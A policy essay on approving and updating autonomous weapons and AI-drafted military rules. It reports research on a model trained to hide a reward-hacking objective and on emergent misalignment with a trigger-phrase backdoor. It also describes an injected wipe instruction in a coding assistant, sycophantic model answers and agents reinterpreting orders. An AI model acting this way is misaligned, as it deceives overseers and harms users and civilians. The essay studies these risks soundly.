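The Pentagon's September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons responds to a rise in drone sightings over military installations. The military reported about 420 in the year to September 2025, up from 230 the year before, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

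The memo that sets the 10-day target for legal reviews also bars a service from repeating a weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to be the Pentagon's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Approval authorities must also use relevant earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions.

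Regulators can reuse approvals responsibly. European regulators validate American airliner certificates without starting again, and the FAA brought its 2024 rules closer to Europe's partly to make that easier. But an airliner is the same machine in both places and has to meet both sets of standards. ExecutiveGov reports that officials must use existing clearances to help commanders who face the same threat. A jammer tested at a desert base could interfere with aircraft at a base beside an airport, even if both bases face the same drones, so whoever reuses an approval should record what surrounded the original tests.

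For a jammer or a net gun of a familiar type, 10 days may be plenty. For a weapon that selects its own targets, a lawyer could read a test report in that time but could not order another 149 trials and wait for the results. The 10 days begin only when the lawyer has the necessary information, so she can delay the start if she can say that something is missing.

The memo discourages officials from using that power. Officials who refuse a request must give a signed explanation, and if a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the person who made it must notify the secretary's office. In a corrected version dated November 5, Hegseth told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The published accounts mention no requirement to explain an approval. In aviation, by contrast,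 a manufacturer must show that its airplane is safe before the FAA lets it carry passengers.

Signed refusals could still help by putting objections on record where others can examine them. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the counter-drone task force will also keep technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all the services. If the services added their accidents and near misses, they would have some of the shared record that makes flying safe.

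But the same task force has the job of removing delays. Under the corrected memo, completed legal reviews go to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The corrected memo also drops a line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel. Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain the changes.

The memo covers only defenses against drones, where the case for advance authorization is strongest. Its effects on safety may become clearer from the *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401*, which the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) Office of Inspector General announced in April 2026. The evaluation will examine how far the services have followed the task force's policies on testing, buying and using these weapons.

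## Updating a system after it has been approved

Suppose the munitions in the invented case pass their trials in March, and in June the enemy's radar crews change their signals. Engineers record the new signals and send the unit a software update, but the commander's test certificate covers only the March version. If the munitions compare signals with stored values, a reviewer can read the old and new values and work out which other transmitters now fit the target profile. She can't do that if the munitions recognize radars with a machine-learning program trained on recordings.

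### Why approval of learned behavior weakens

To build such a program, engineers give it thousands of labeled examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. There may be millions of these numbers, and no single one stands for "military radar." Nobody wrote the rule the program follows, so a lawyer or safety officer has no rule to read.

Researchers can still search a model for hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues deliberately trained a language model to exploit flaws in the software that scores answers during training. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Four teams who had not been told about this then examined the model. The three with access to its training data and internal numbers worked out what it was doing. The fourth could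 only question it from outside, and failed. A military that rents a commercial model may be in the fourth team's position. Its task would also be harder, because the researchers had planted a hidden objective, whereas an ordinary reviewer doesn't know whether there is one to find.

Reviewers rely on tests, which can mislead them when conditions change. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). A good average in trials establishes reliability but not predictability.

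In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) showed leading models pictures of familiar things, such as a dog or the Adidas logo, and asked them to count the legs or stripes. The models counted correctly. When the researchers altered the pictures, for example by adding a fifth leg or a fourth stripe, average accuracy fell to about 17 percent. Most of the wrong answers would have been right for an ordinary dog or logo. Those models date from early 2025 and newer ones may count better, but a tester who used only ordinary pictures would have reported a nearly perfect score. For a weapon that looks for tanks, the sheet-metal sheds that crews in Ukraine have welded over their tanks are the same kind of alteration.

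An update can also change behavior that its makers did not intend to change. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security holes and did not mention them. When they then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions the share was about 6 percent. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had requested it for a security class. In another version, the model gave harmful answers almost only when a particular phrase appeared in the question, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen very few of them.

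The researchers trained on bad examples, and a program that only sorts radio signals has far fewer behaviors to disturb. But it has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because retraining adjusts numbers that the program uses for every signal. Engineers have known for decades that a network can get worse at old tasks while learning new ones. A munition retrained on the enemy's new signals might start attacking a weather radar it used to ignore, even though no weather radar appears in the new data.

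### Learning in flight, retraining and replacement

How much of the original approval still applies depends on the kind of change. If a munition learns in flight, the version that dives on the target may never have been tested. Four identical munitions could become four different systems after three hours over different valleys. The enemy could influence what they learn, for instance by switching decoys on and off. Officials can approve only the learning method and limits on how far the learning may go, and without a radio link nobody can inspect the result before the strike.

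A system retrained between missions stays the same long enough to test. The update doesn't affect the warhead, the mission or the procedures, so the earlier judgments about them still apply. But the rate of false matches has to be measured again, and it is the figure the commander most needs to estimate civilian harm. Her authorization should therefore name the software version it covers and lapse when someone installs another.

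Replacing the underlying model is a bigger change. Test results for the old model are evidence about a different system, and only the parts that don't depend on the model, such as a separate timer that disables the warhead, keep their approval. In Davidovic's example, a commander tells a software agent to maintain air superiority over a sector. A new model may break the same order into different tasks from the ones the commander saw in training exercises.

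In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). NSPM-11, the White House's June memorandum, requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent a supplier from swapping models unannounced. But somebody has to decide which changes are material, and Betley and colleagues' experiment suggests that a change may be material even if it looks minor to its makers.

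### The directive's rule on later changes

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires testers to check, after any later change, that "critical safety features have not been degraded." They must also identify and test any new operating states, meaning conditions such as searching, tracking or disarmed. If an update alters how the weapon moves between states, they may have to retest the whole system.

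Checking an update for new operating states suits software that people write line by line. A retrained munition, however, may search, track and attack in the same order as before while treating a different set of signals as radars, so testers looking for new states would find none. They would still catch the problem if officials counted the rate of false matches as a critical safety feature, which would be a sensible reading of the directive but not a required one.

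A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The services may ask a Pentagon working group whether a change is large enough, but they don't have to. Small changes can add up. Suppose a system's rate of false matches starts at 2 percent and each monthly update raises it by a tenth. The first update would bring it to 2.2 percent, which few people would call substantial, but after 12 updates it would be 6.3 percent. Officials would notice the drift only if they compared each version with the one the senior reviewers had approved, not just with the previous month's.

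The counter-drone memo reported by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer allows a repeat safety review only when a material change creates a new risk. But people often have to test a learned program to find out whether a change has created a new risk, so they can't wait until they know of one before testing.

Another Pentagon rule, in force since September 8, is more useful for tracing faults later. Programs must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. This approval is a real check on code, which the person can read, but it helps much less with changes to a trained model's weights.

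### Approving the changes in advance

Makers of medical devices that use AI also want to retrain them after they go on sale, and in 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve some of these changes in advance. A manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance.

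*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, by Vecchione, summarizes the three parts of such a plan. The manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects. The second part includes the acceptance test, with a passing score chosen beforehand. If an update fails the test, the manufacturer keeps the old version.

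For the eye test described earlier, a hypothetical plan might let the maker retrain the software on more photographs from the same camera, as long as it still detected at least 85 percent of sick patients and cleared at least 82.5 percent of healthy ones in a new group. The maker could not use the plan to start testing pregnant patients.

In a 2019 discussion paper that led to these plans, the FDA described hypothetical software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Under an agreed plan, the maker could retrain it to give fewer false alarms. But the maker would need a new review to advertise that the software could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, because doctors would then use the alarm for a different purpose. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the current guidance also covers which modifications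 still require a new submission.

Such a plan authorizes updates in advance. FDA officials judge once the kinds of change, the method and the test, and the manufacturer's staff then decide whether each new version has passed. FDA officials decide again only when a change falls outside the plan.

A weapon could have a similar plan. For the munitions, it might let engineers retrain on new recordings of radar models already on the approved list, but require a new approval to add a radar model or remove a civilian signal from the test. Each update would have to ignore every civilian signal that earlier versions ignored, as well as 149 new ones. A named officer outside the engineering team would sign the result.

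The comparison with medicine is weaker in one important way. Enemy crews, unlike diabetes, will study what the munitions attack and adapt to avoid being recognized, so a test that was realistic in March may be out of date by June. Someone with current intelligence therefore has to decide each time whether the agreed test still resembles the battlefield. The plan can't settle that in advance, so it should have a short expiry date.

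### Frozen models in European aviation

European regulators have been stricter about when a model may change. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which covers systems that assist pilots or work alongside them. Because nobody can trace a learned program's behavior back to written requirements, EASA asks applicants for evidence about the data and the training process, which it calls learning assurance.

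An applicant first defines the conditions in which the system will work. For a camera that recognizes runways, these might be a range of weather, light and approach angles. The applicant then has to show that the training data represent those conditions, keep separate data for the final test, and build the system to monitor whether its inputs in flight stay within them.

EASA's guidance covers only models that are frozen at approval, which excludes a model that keeps learning in flight. Engineers can retrain the model on the ground, but a person then has to decide whether the new version is acceptable. This approach requires more new decisions than a medical change control plan does, so updates are slower. EASA proposed its first formal rules on AI for consultation in November 2025.

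Armed forces could borrow the in-flight monitoring sooner than the rest. A munition could break off its attack when it receives signals unlike any in its training data, even if no one foresaw them. But the monitor can also miss unfamiliar inputs, especially ones an enemy has designed to look ordinary, so engineers would have to test the monitor too.

### Monthly updates and the 30-day target

Testers need 149 trials without an error to rule out an error rate of 2 percent with 95 percent confidence, and 2,995 to rule out a rate of 0.1 percent. They would need new test signals for each update, because engineers who know the old test tend to produce versions that pass it, even unintentionally.

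Frequent updates also make it more likely that a bad version will pass testing. A version with a true error rate of 2 percent would pass 149 trials about 5 percent of the time. If all 12 updates in a year were that bad, the chance that at least one passed would be about 45 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, testers would need 271 trials per update.

| What the test must rule out | New trials per update | Trials a year, with monthly updates | Trials a day, to finish in 30 days |
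|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of 2% | 149 | 1,788 | 5 |
| Error rate of 2%, across a year's updates | 271 | 3,252 | 9 |
| Error rate of 0.1% | 2,995 | 35,940 | 100 |

A laboratory that plays recorded signals to a receiver could run 100 trials in an afternoon, but collecting that many new and varied recordings every month would be hard. Crews flying real munitions past real radars would need longer to run the same number of trials. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February. Most are not weapons, but if ten were target recognizers with monthly updates, testing them to the 0.1 percent standard would take 359,400 new trials a year.

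The Department of War's (2026) January AI strategy sets a deadline of about the same length. It directs the Pentagon's AI office to get the latest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The deadline applies to suppliers' AI models, so it would not by itself require a new version of a radar-hunting munition every month. It matters more for software that helps run an attack, since one project in the strategy would build AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution."

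Thirty days would have to cover security checks, installation and training as well as tests. In the strategy, Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive's rule on testing after changes is Department policy, so the board could apparently waive it.

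There is a good military argument for updating quickly. A recognizer last updated in March may miss every radar the enemy retuned in June, and friendly pilots could die as a result. In October, two officials in charge of the autonomous warfare effort wrote that their goal is "a system built to adapt at scale," MeriTalk reported. But a new version may do worse than the old one, and the commander cannot know whether it does without a test.

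The Pentagon could get most of the speed it needs by installing a new model immediately for office work and exercises while keeping the approved version for anything connected with the use of force. Testers could run both versions on the same recorded signals and have people examine each case where their outputs differ. Those cases would show where the update changed the munition's behavior, including in situations the engineers had not thought to check, but only for the recorded signals.

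Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the June memorandum ordered the directive's revision. He asked what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The memorandum gave officials until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems. If those methods specify how many new trials an update needs and who must sign off on it before troops use it, a commander would have some basis for trusting a version that is only a month old.

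## Letting AI draft doctrine, rules of engagement and test plans

The US position does not require a person to approve each strike because people have already exercised judgment when writing the doctrine, the rules and the tests. If a language model drafts those documents, that argument depends on how much judgment people add afterward. There is good public evidence that AI helps write Army manuals and military software, but hardly any on whether it helps write rules of engagement.

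### What the Army and the Pentagon have disclosed

The Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, writes the manuals on how the Army fights. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) is the Army's own account of how its doctrine writers use AI. They use it to search hundreds of texts for historical examples, correct grammar and look for ideas when they are stuck. One of the writers, Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, gave an AI tool some initial thoughts, got back three paragraphs and kept one sentence.

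McMahan also described a use of AI that comes closer to deciding what the doctrine will contain. According to Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, he may take 10 to 30 reports, ask the software what is always true in them, and then have it search existing manuals for matching ideas. Experts check the resulting language. The doctrine writers started with a military chatbot called CamoGPT and now also use approved versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon program.

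The tools make mistakes, such as citing articles that do not exist. One wrote a test question from an outdated manual, and the officer preparing the test noticed only because he or she was an expert on the topic. The directorate's head, Richard Creed, says that people will review every line. According to DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine*, the Army describes the changes so far as minimal, and it was unclear which data the tools draw on. The directorate is also planning a purpose-built tool that should especially help doctrine authors at the Army's specialist centers, where people and time are often scarce. Those centers may also have the fewest people to check its output.

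None of these accounts mentions rules of engagement. Militaries usually keep such rules secret, so the omission is weak evidence about whether they use AI to draft them. The Pentagon issued an instruction for its press offices, *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but the Army's account of doctrine writing describes only training and the director's guidance.

The Pentagon's January AI strategy makes promises about planning tools, but there is also little public evidence about what commands use now. Davidovic describes Lattice, Anduril's command system, which can recommend actions such as sending a drone for a closer look and pass orders to equipment. She found no public evidence that it has a language model at its core.

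The use of AI to write software is better documented. Engineers at the Navy's surface warfare center in Dahlgren, Virginia, use an internal AI service and reject about 70 percent of the code it generates before it reaches production, an official there told GovCIO Media (*Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*). That suggests someone is reading the code, but it doesn't show how many mistakes remain in the other 30 percent. Davidovic writes that language models also build simulations for testing, but gives no examples from particular weapons.

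### Drafting regulations at the Transportation Department

Citing department records and interviews with six staff members, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Transportation Department planned to draft federal regulations with Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes.

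At a demonstration in December, a presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. He entered a topic, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule, though one staff member recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation itself. Another employee took this to mean that staff would mostly proofread. The department has reportedly already used AI to draft an unpublished FAA rule.

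This plan is far more ambitious than the Army's practice, and some federal technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider effort. But the public can comment on a proposed civilian regulation, and a court can strike it down if the agency has not reasoned properly. Rules of engagement face neither check, so someone in the chain of command has to do any thinking the drafters skip.

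### The September 2026 software instruction

The Pentagon does have binding rules for AI-generated code. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since September 8, treats such code as "unverified input" and keeps developers fully accountable for its security, function and integrity. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that staff could be held responsible if things go badly.

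All AI-generated code, including automated tests, must undergo the "same or similar" review and security testing as human-written code. Reviewers must check for security vulnerabilities, safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs. For each capability that uses AI, officials must set measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them in operation. According to Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a draft of the instruction called the required record of models and datasets an AI bill of materials, by analogy with the list of components that software suppliers provide.

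These rules give an investigator much to work with after a failure, but they have limits for anyone relying on early judgment:

- "Unverified input" refers to code, so the label does not cover a draft manual, a rule of engagement or a test plan written in prose.
- The instruction exempts research and prototypes until the software moves into acquisition or operational use. By then a model may have written much of a munition's software.
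- The rules on AI do not require different authors for a program and its tests. The records would show that one model wrote both, but nothing forbids it.

The instruction also makes later tests depend more on earlier ones. Operational testers must accept validated results from automated tests as evidence if the tests are realistic enough, and developers and operational testers may evaluate data from the same test events. This saves time, but if an AI-written test leaves out a kind of civilian radar, both evaluations may miss it. The instruction still requires operational testing in realistic conditions, and it requires periodic independent government cybersecurity tests because automation supplies only part of the evidence.

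### A draft narrows the choices

Suppose a staff officer asks a model for a rule to protect hospitals, and the draft forbids attacks within 300 meters of one. Her colleagues argue about the number and settle on 400, but nobody asks whether distance is the right measure. A clinic in a truck that moves every day won't be on any list of hospitals, and smoke from a burning fuel depot can poison patients much more than 400 meters away.

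The first number people see also affects the one they settle on. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 for those who had seen 10 and 45 for those who had seen 65. The wheel plainly had nothing to do with the answer, but a number in a competent-looking draft seems to have a reason behind it.

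Ascher (2026) argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that models also do best on subjects people have written about often. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, is writing about civilian agencies and bases his argument on how models generally behave, not on an experiment. If he is right, a model should be good at restating settled practice and weaker on a weapon with little history. McMahan's question about what is always the case carries a similar risk. If one report in 30 describes a crew that broke off an attack because of something unexpected, a search for what the reports have in common will leave it out.

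Staff officers can think narrowly without AI, for example by copying the rules from the last war. Having a model produce five different kinds of rule and the best objection to each might give them more to consider, and Ascher recommends asking for counterarguments. But he warns that models' answers tend to match what users want to hear, so an officer who asks for a case for looser rules will probably get one.

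### One model writes the system and its tests

In the invented radar mission, the commander's order gives the munitions six hours. A model writing the timer software takes this to mean six hours of searching, although she meant six hours from launch. The munitions take 40 minutes to reach the area, so they could strike up to 40 minutes after her authorization ends. If the same model also writes the test, it may repeat the mistake and check that the weapon disables itself after six hours of searching. The weapon would then pass, and a reviewer comparing the code with the test would find no mismatch.

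A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a program has 40 requirements and the model has a 5 percent chance of misreading each one. If someone else writes the tests and independently has a 5 percent chance of making the same mistake, the expected number of misreadings that get past the tests is 40 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.1. If the model also writes the tests and repeats its misreading 80 percent of the time, the expected number is 40 × 0.05 × 0.8, or 1.6, 16 times as many.

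Errors by separate authors are not fully independent, however. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain, so the figure of 0.1 is probably too optimistic. The programmers were human, so the experiment does not show how often a language model repeats its own mistakes.

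Ascher suggests asking a model the same question more than once and having more confidence if its answers agree. This is a weak safeguard because it catches random variation but not consistent errors. If the model misreads "six hours" the same way each time, its answers will agree and still be wrong.

A single coding tool can also spread one fault into many programs. According to War on the Rocks, an attacker inserted an instruction into Amazon's AI coding assistant in July 2025, telling it to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources. The compromised version was available for two days, and only a syntax error in the attacker's code prevented damage. If engineers use one tool for both a weapon's software and its tests, an attacker who compromises the tool may be able to alter both.

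### Reviewers approve more than they can weigh

Code.mil, a Pentagon software site, states that generative AI changes the role of engineers "from creators to reviewers". Careful review takes time. If a model drafts 80 pages of procedures with 120 distances, time limits and confidence levels, a colonel with two hours has at most one minute to check each number. When her staff wrote such documents themselves, they had to choose each number and would have argued over some of them before the draft reached her.

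Creed's promise that people will review every line is aimed at accuracy. McMahan can discover that a 1994 article by a Colonel Jones does not exist, but he cannot look up whether 300 meters is far enough. A reviewer could therefore correct every factual error in a draft without judging whether its thresholds are right. Each reviewer may also assume that the officer who prompted the model chose the numbers, another form of mutual deferral.

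Readers also tend to treat a long, careful document as a sign that somebody has thought carefully. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites Tara Aida's argument that federal rulemaking law may be mistaken in treating written text as a sign of careful thought now that text takes little effort to produce. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, but the argument does not depend on that view.

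Ascher concludes that agencies should generate no more text than their staff can properly review, and should avoid AI where checking its output takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer, in his example, can easily check whether a rule is consistent with one court case but would struggle to confirm that it is consistent with all of them. A military lawyer can check a draft against a standing order on hospitals in a few minutes, but to confirm that the draft leaves out no kind of protected site, she would have to make the list herself.

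### Software that keeps interpreting the order

An AI-drafted rule at least stays the same after someone signs it. Davidovic is concerned with agents that keep interpreting their instructions during an operation, which she argues moves initiative and interpretation from people to the machine. In older systems, she writes, people fixed when the software had to ask for human input. An agent built on a language model can decide when to ask, and even if engineers specify when it must, the model interprets what they wrote.

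The agent's memory can also change how much confidence it requires before proceeding. In her example, the agent recalls that tree shade altered the color of a certain enemy vehicle in an earlier encounter, so it may accept lower confidence than before. Nobody has approved that change, even if a person approved the original threshold.

Davidovic considers the objection that judgment during development and testing is enough. She accepts that people need not decide every step, but she requires human judgment to be part of the ordinary explanation of why a strike happened. She thinks neither the commander's intent nor the developers' can explain the result if an agent has broken down the commander's goal, reordered the parts and revised them from memory.

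She also does not think that having a person approve the final strike solves the problem. She compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. The comparison also applies to drafting, because a military officer who approves a rule based on a model's summary of 30 reports has seen only what the summary included.

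Davidovic's conclusion is too strong where the system still has limits that the model cannot reinterpret. If a separate device disables the weapon at a boundary, the commander's decision explains why nothing outside the boundary was hit. She also recommends keeping some parts of these systems outside the model's control. Her argument is strongest for the choice of targets inside the limits.

### Working practice

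**People should set the aims and the numerical thresholds before anyone asks for a draft.** For the radar mission, the commander and the test director could start with a short list:

| Threshold | Who sets it | What that person must be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The search ends six hours after launch | The commander | Why her information about the area will still be good in the sixth hour |
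| Fewer than 2 percent of civilian radars encountered are false matches | The test director | Why the trial radars resemble those in the area |
| A munition disables itself after 15 minutes without a signal | The commander, advised by engineers | Why 15 minutes and not five, given the expected jamming |

A model can then put the list into the required format and look for gaps or contradictions. The wheel experiment supports this order, though it did not involve officers or military rules. The FDA's change control plans follow the same order.

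**Tests and code should have different authors**, and the test author should work from the commander's order without seeing the code. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that separate authors will still make some of the same errors, especially on the hardest cases, so a person should write the tests for the limits that matter most. A second company's model is better than the same model used twice, but both may have been trained on much of the same text. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* recommends checking AI output with both traditional tests and tests designed for AI.

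**A named person should defend each threshold** to someone who can reject it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes gave bad advice. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. This was a laboratory study, so the effect on tired wartime staff could be smaller. The 737 MAX shows what can happen without such a defense, since nobody outside Boeing successfully challenged the assumption that pilots would react within seconds.

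Ascher recommends that the person who questions a threshold also see the prompts behind the draft, because they can reveal that someone asked for a particular conclusion. The Pentagon instruction does not require staff to keep prompts, so a commander would have to order them to do so.

These steps are worth the time for any number that determines whether a weapon may strike. If nobody can explain such a number, the commander should withhold authorization until someone can. The steps would be excessive for correcting grammar or finding historical examples.

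## Choosing the decisions that must stay individual

An authorization may permit attacks that a person should have decided one at a time, even if somebody can explain every threshold in it. A commander could not use a minimum distance from a hospital or a maximum rate of false matches to decide in advance whether to kill a particular general during truce talks. Whoever writes an authorization needs to separate the attacks it can cover from those it should leave to someone who knows the target. Five questions are enough to sort most attacks.

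**Could facts that matter change between authorization and impact?** A person who decides early judges the facts as they are then. Her judgment will still fit a minefield that looks the same tomorrow, but if refugees may fill a road at dawn, a decision made at midnight can't be relied on in the morning. Elapsed time is a poor guide on its own, as the comparison of a bunker with a railway station showed.

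A decision may need to stay individual if it weighs unlike things, such as civilian lives against military gain. Nobody can measure how many residents' lives a bridge is worth the way engineers can measure how often a sensor confuses two radars, and the answer depends on the bridge's value to the enemy that day. A commander can set a limit on expected civilian deaths in advance, but she does so without knowing what each strike would gain, so the limit works better for forbidding strikes above it than for permitting strikes below it.

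One test for whether a decision must stay individual is whether its harm can be undone or contained. If a jammer brings down the wrong drone, the owner loses only property. Nobody can undo a death, so judging by reversibility alone would mean a person had to decide on almost every lethal attack. Containment distinguishes between lethal attacks, because they differ in how much more harm could follow before somebody could stop it. That harm is far greater for 40 munitions with a shared fault, or for a strike on a dam, than for one munition in a field.

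**Could the strike widen the war?** In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Five days later Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. The drone hit its intended target, but no test of the weapon could have settled whether to carry out the strike. That depended on how Iran would respond, which political leaders must judge using current information.

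**Would a person at that moment have the time and information to decide better?** Hours after Iran's missile attack, an Iranian air-defense crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran and killed all 176 people aboard. An Iranian commander said the operator took it for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. A person did judge that target, but few people could have judged well under those conditions. A decision made in advance to close the airspace that night would have protected the passengers better.

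The reasons to wait and decide on each strike individually are that the facts may change, the values at stake may be hard to compare, the harm may be lasting, and the conflict may escalate. Waiting helps only if a person would have enough time and information to judge the strike well. If a person could do so and the reasons to wait are strong, a person should make the decision. Advance authorization is enough when those reasons are weak, even if a person would have time to review the strike.

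The hard case is an attack where there are strong reasons to wait but nobody is able to judge it. Letting the machine go ahead is justified only if holding fire would cause comparable harm, though supporters of autonomy sometimes treat the lack of a human judge as reason enough. A crew under rocket fire may die if it waits, but a commander hunting trucks near a town can usually let one go. She should change the operation so that a person can judge the strike, or call it off.

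### Eight kinds of attack

| Attack | Reasons to wait | Could a person decide better at the time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down incoming rockets | Weak. A rocket's path barely changes in seconds, and the interceptor destroys an object | Rarely | Advance authorization, with an operator who can shut the system down |
| Clearing sea mines | Weak. Mines move little and nobody is aboard | Often, but with little to gain | Advance authorization, with a person examining doubtful objects |
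| Attacking radars at sea | Mixed. Ships move, and a mistake could bring in another country | Often, if there is a radio link | Advance authorization only where other shipping has left, otherwise case by case |
| Attacking vehicles near a town | Strong. Civilians can arrive within minutes | Yes, with live video | Case by case |
| Attacking a named person | Strong. His company and location change, and his death may widen the war | Usually | Case by case, with a second check just before impact |
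| Striking a school or hospital said to be in military use | Strong. The claim may be old or false, and the harm very great | Usually | Case by case, on fresh evidence |
| Strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm | Strong. The decision is mostly a weighing of unlike things | Usually | Case by case, by a more senior person |
| Nuclear use | Strongest on every count | Under terrible pressure | Always a person's decision |

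Nobody lives at sea, but a munition that homes in on radar signals there could sink a neutral ship. Different navies buy radars from the same foreign suppliers, and warships may also carry ordinary navigation radars like those on fishing boats. A ship moving at 30 knots covers only about 55 kilometers in an hour, so a commander with a radio link often has time to check the target. In the invented case, moving the four munitions offshore would remove the risk to the apartment buildings but add the risk of drawing a neutral country into the war.

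A named person is the most specific kind of target, and officials may study his file for months before adding him to a list. Listing him doesn't approve a particular strike, and it doesn't establish that he is in the car being targeted or whether his children are with him. Those facts become known in the last few minutes before a strike, so the person watching then needs the authority to refuse it.

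Schools and hospitals are often at risk because target information is outdated. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports on a missile attack that killed 175 people, mostly young girls, at a school near an Iranian military base. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that outdated information had led the Pentagon's Maven targeting software to the school, which had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. This is one scholar's account of a disputed event. If he is right, an officer who approved the target from its database entry would have made the same mistake, so an individual decision has to include a recent look at the building. Even if the enemy is misusing a hospital, the law of war generally requires an attacker to give a warning first and see whether the misuse stops, which nobody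 can do in advance.

A threshold for expected civilian harm works only if somebody estimates the harm of each strike. The munitions in the invented case cannot do this, so the commander cannot know when one of them is about to exceed the threshold. If nobody can make the estimate, she should treat the strike as above the threshold.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, proposes that a second officer approve any AI-recommended strike above a limit that each unit sets, with a maximum delay written into the procedure. In its opening scenario, a commander receives a recommendation from an ally's software at 2:47 a.m. and has 90 seconds to decide, of which the legal adviser gets 30. A second officer looking at the same screen for the same 90 seconds would add little, for the reasons that make mutual deferral dangerous. The rule would work better if the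 second officer had a separate source of information and if an unanswered request counted as a refusal. The article's script for the lawyer includes a useful question for this purpose: what would you ask if you had ten more seconds?

### When individual approval makes things worse

Suppose 20 rockets approach a base at once and each is in the air for 30 seconds. An operator who needs two seconds to approve each interception would take 40 seconds, so some rockets would land before he reached them. He would also be relying on the radar, since he could not see the rockets himself. The useful human decisions come earlier, when someone chooses where to place the interceptor battery, and later, when an operator notices something wrong and turns it off.

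Approval also requires a radio link, which an enemy could jam, and a ship that transmits to its drones may reveal its position. That risk is more serious for a ship defending itself than for one looking for targets.

A weak check can also lead other people to take less care, as with the tester and the operator who each relaxed because the other was checking. Suppose a target profile admits five civilian vehicles, and engineers loosen it to admit ten because a person will approve each strike. An operator with five seconds for each vehicle might reject two of the ten. The weapon would then attack eight civilian vehicles, compared with five under the original profile and no operator.

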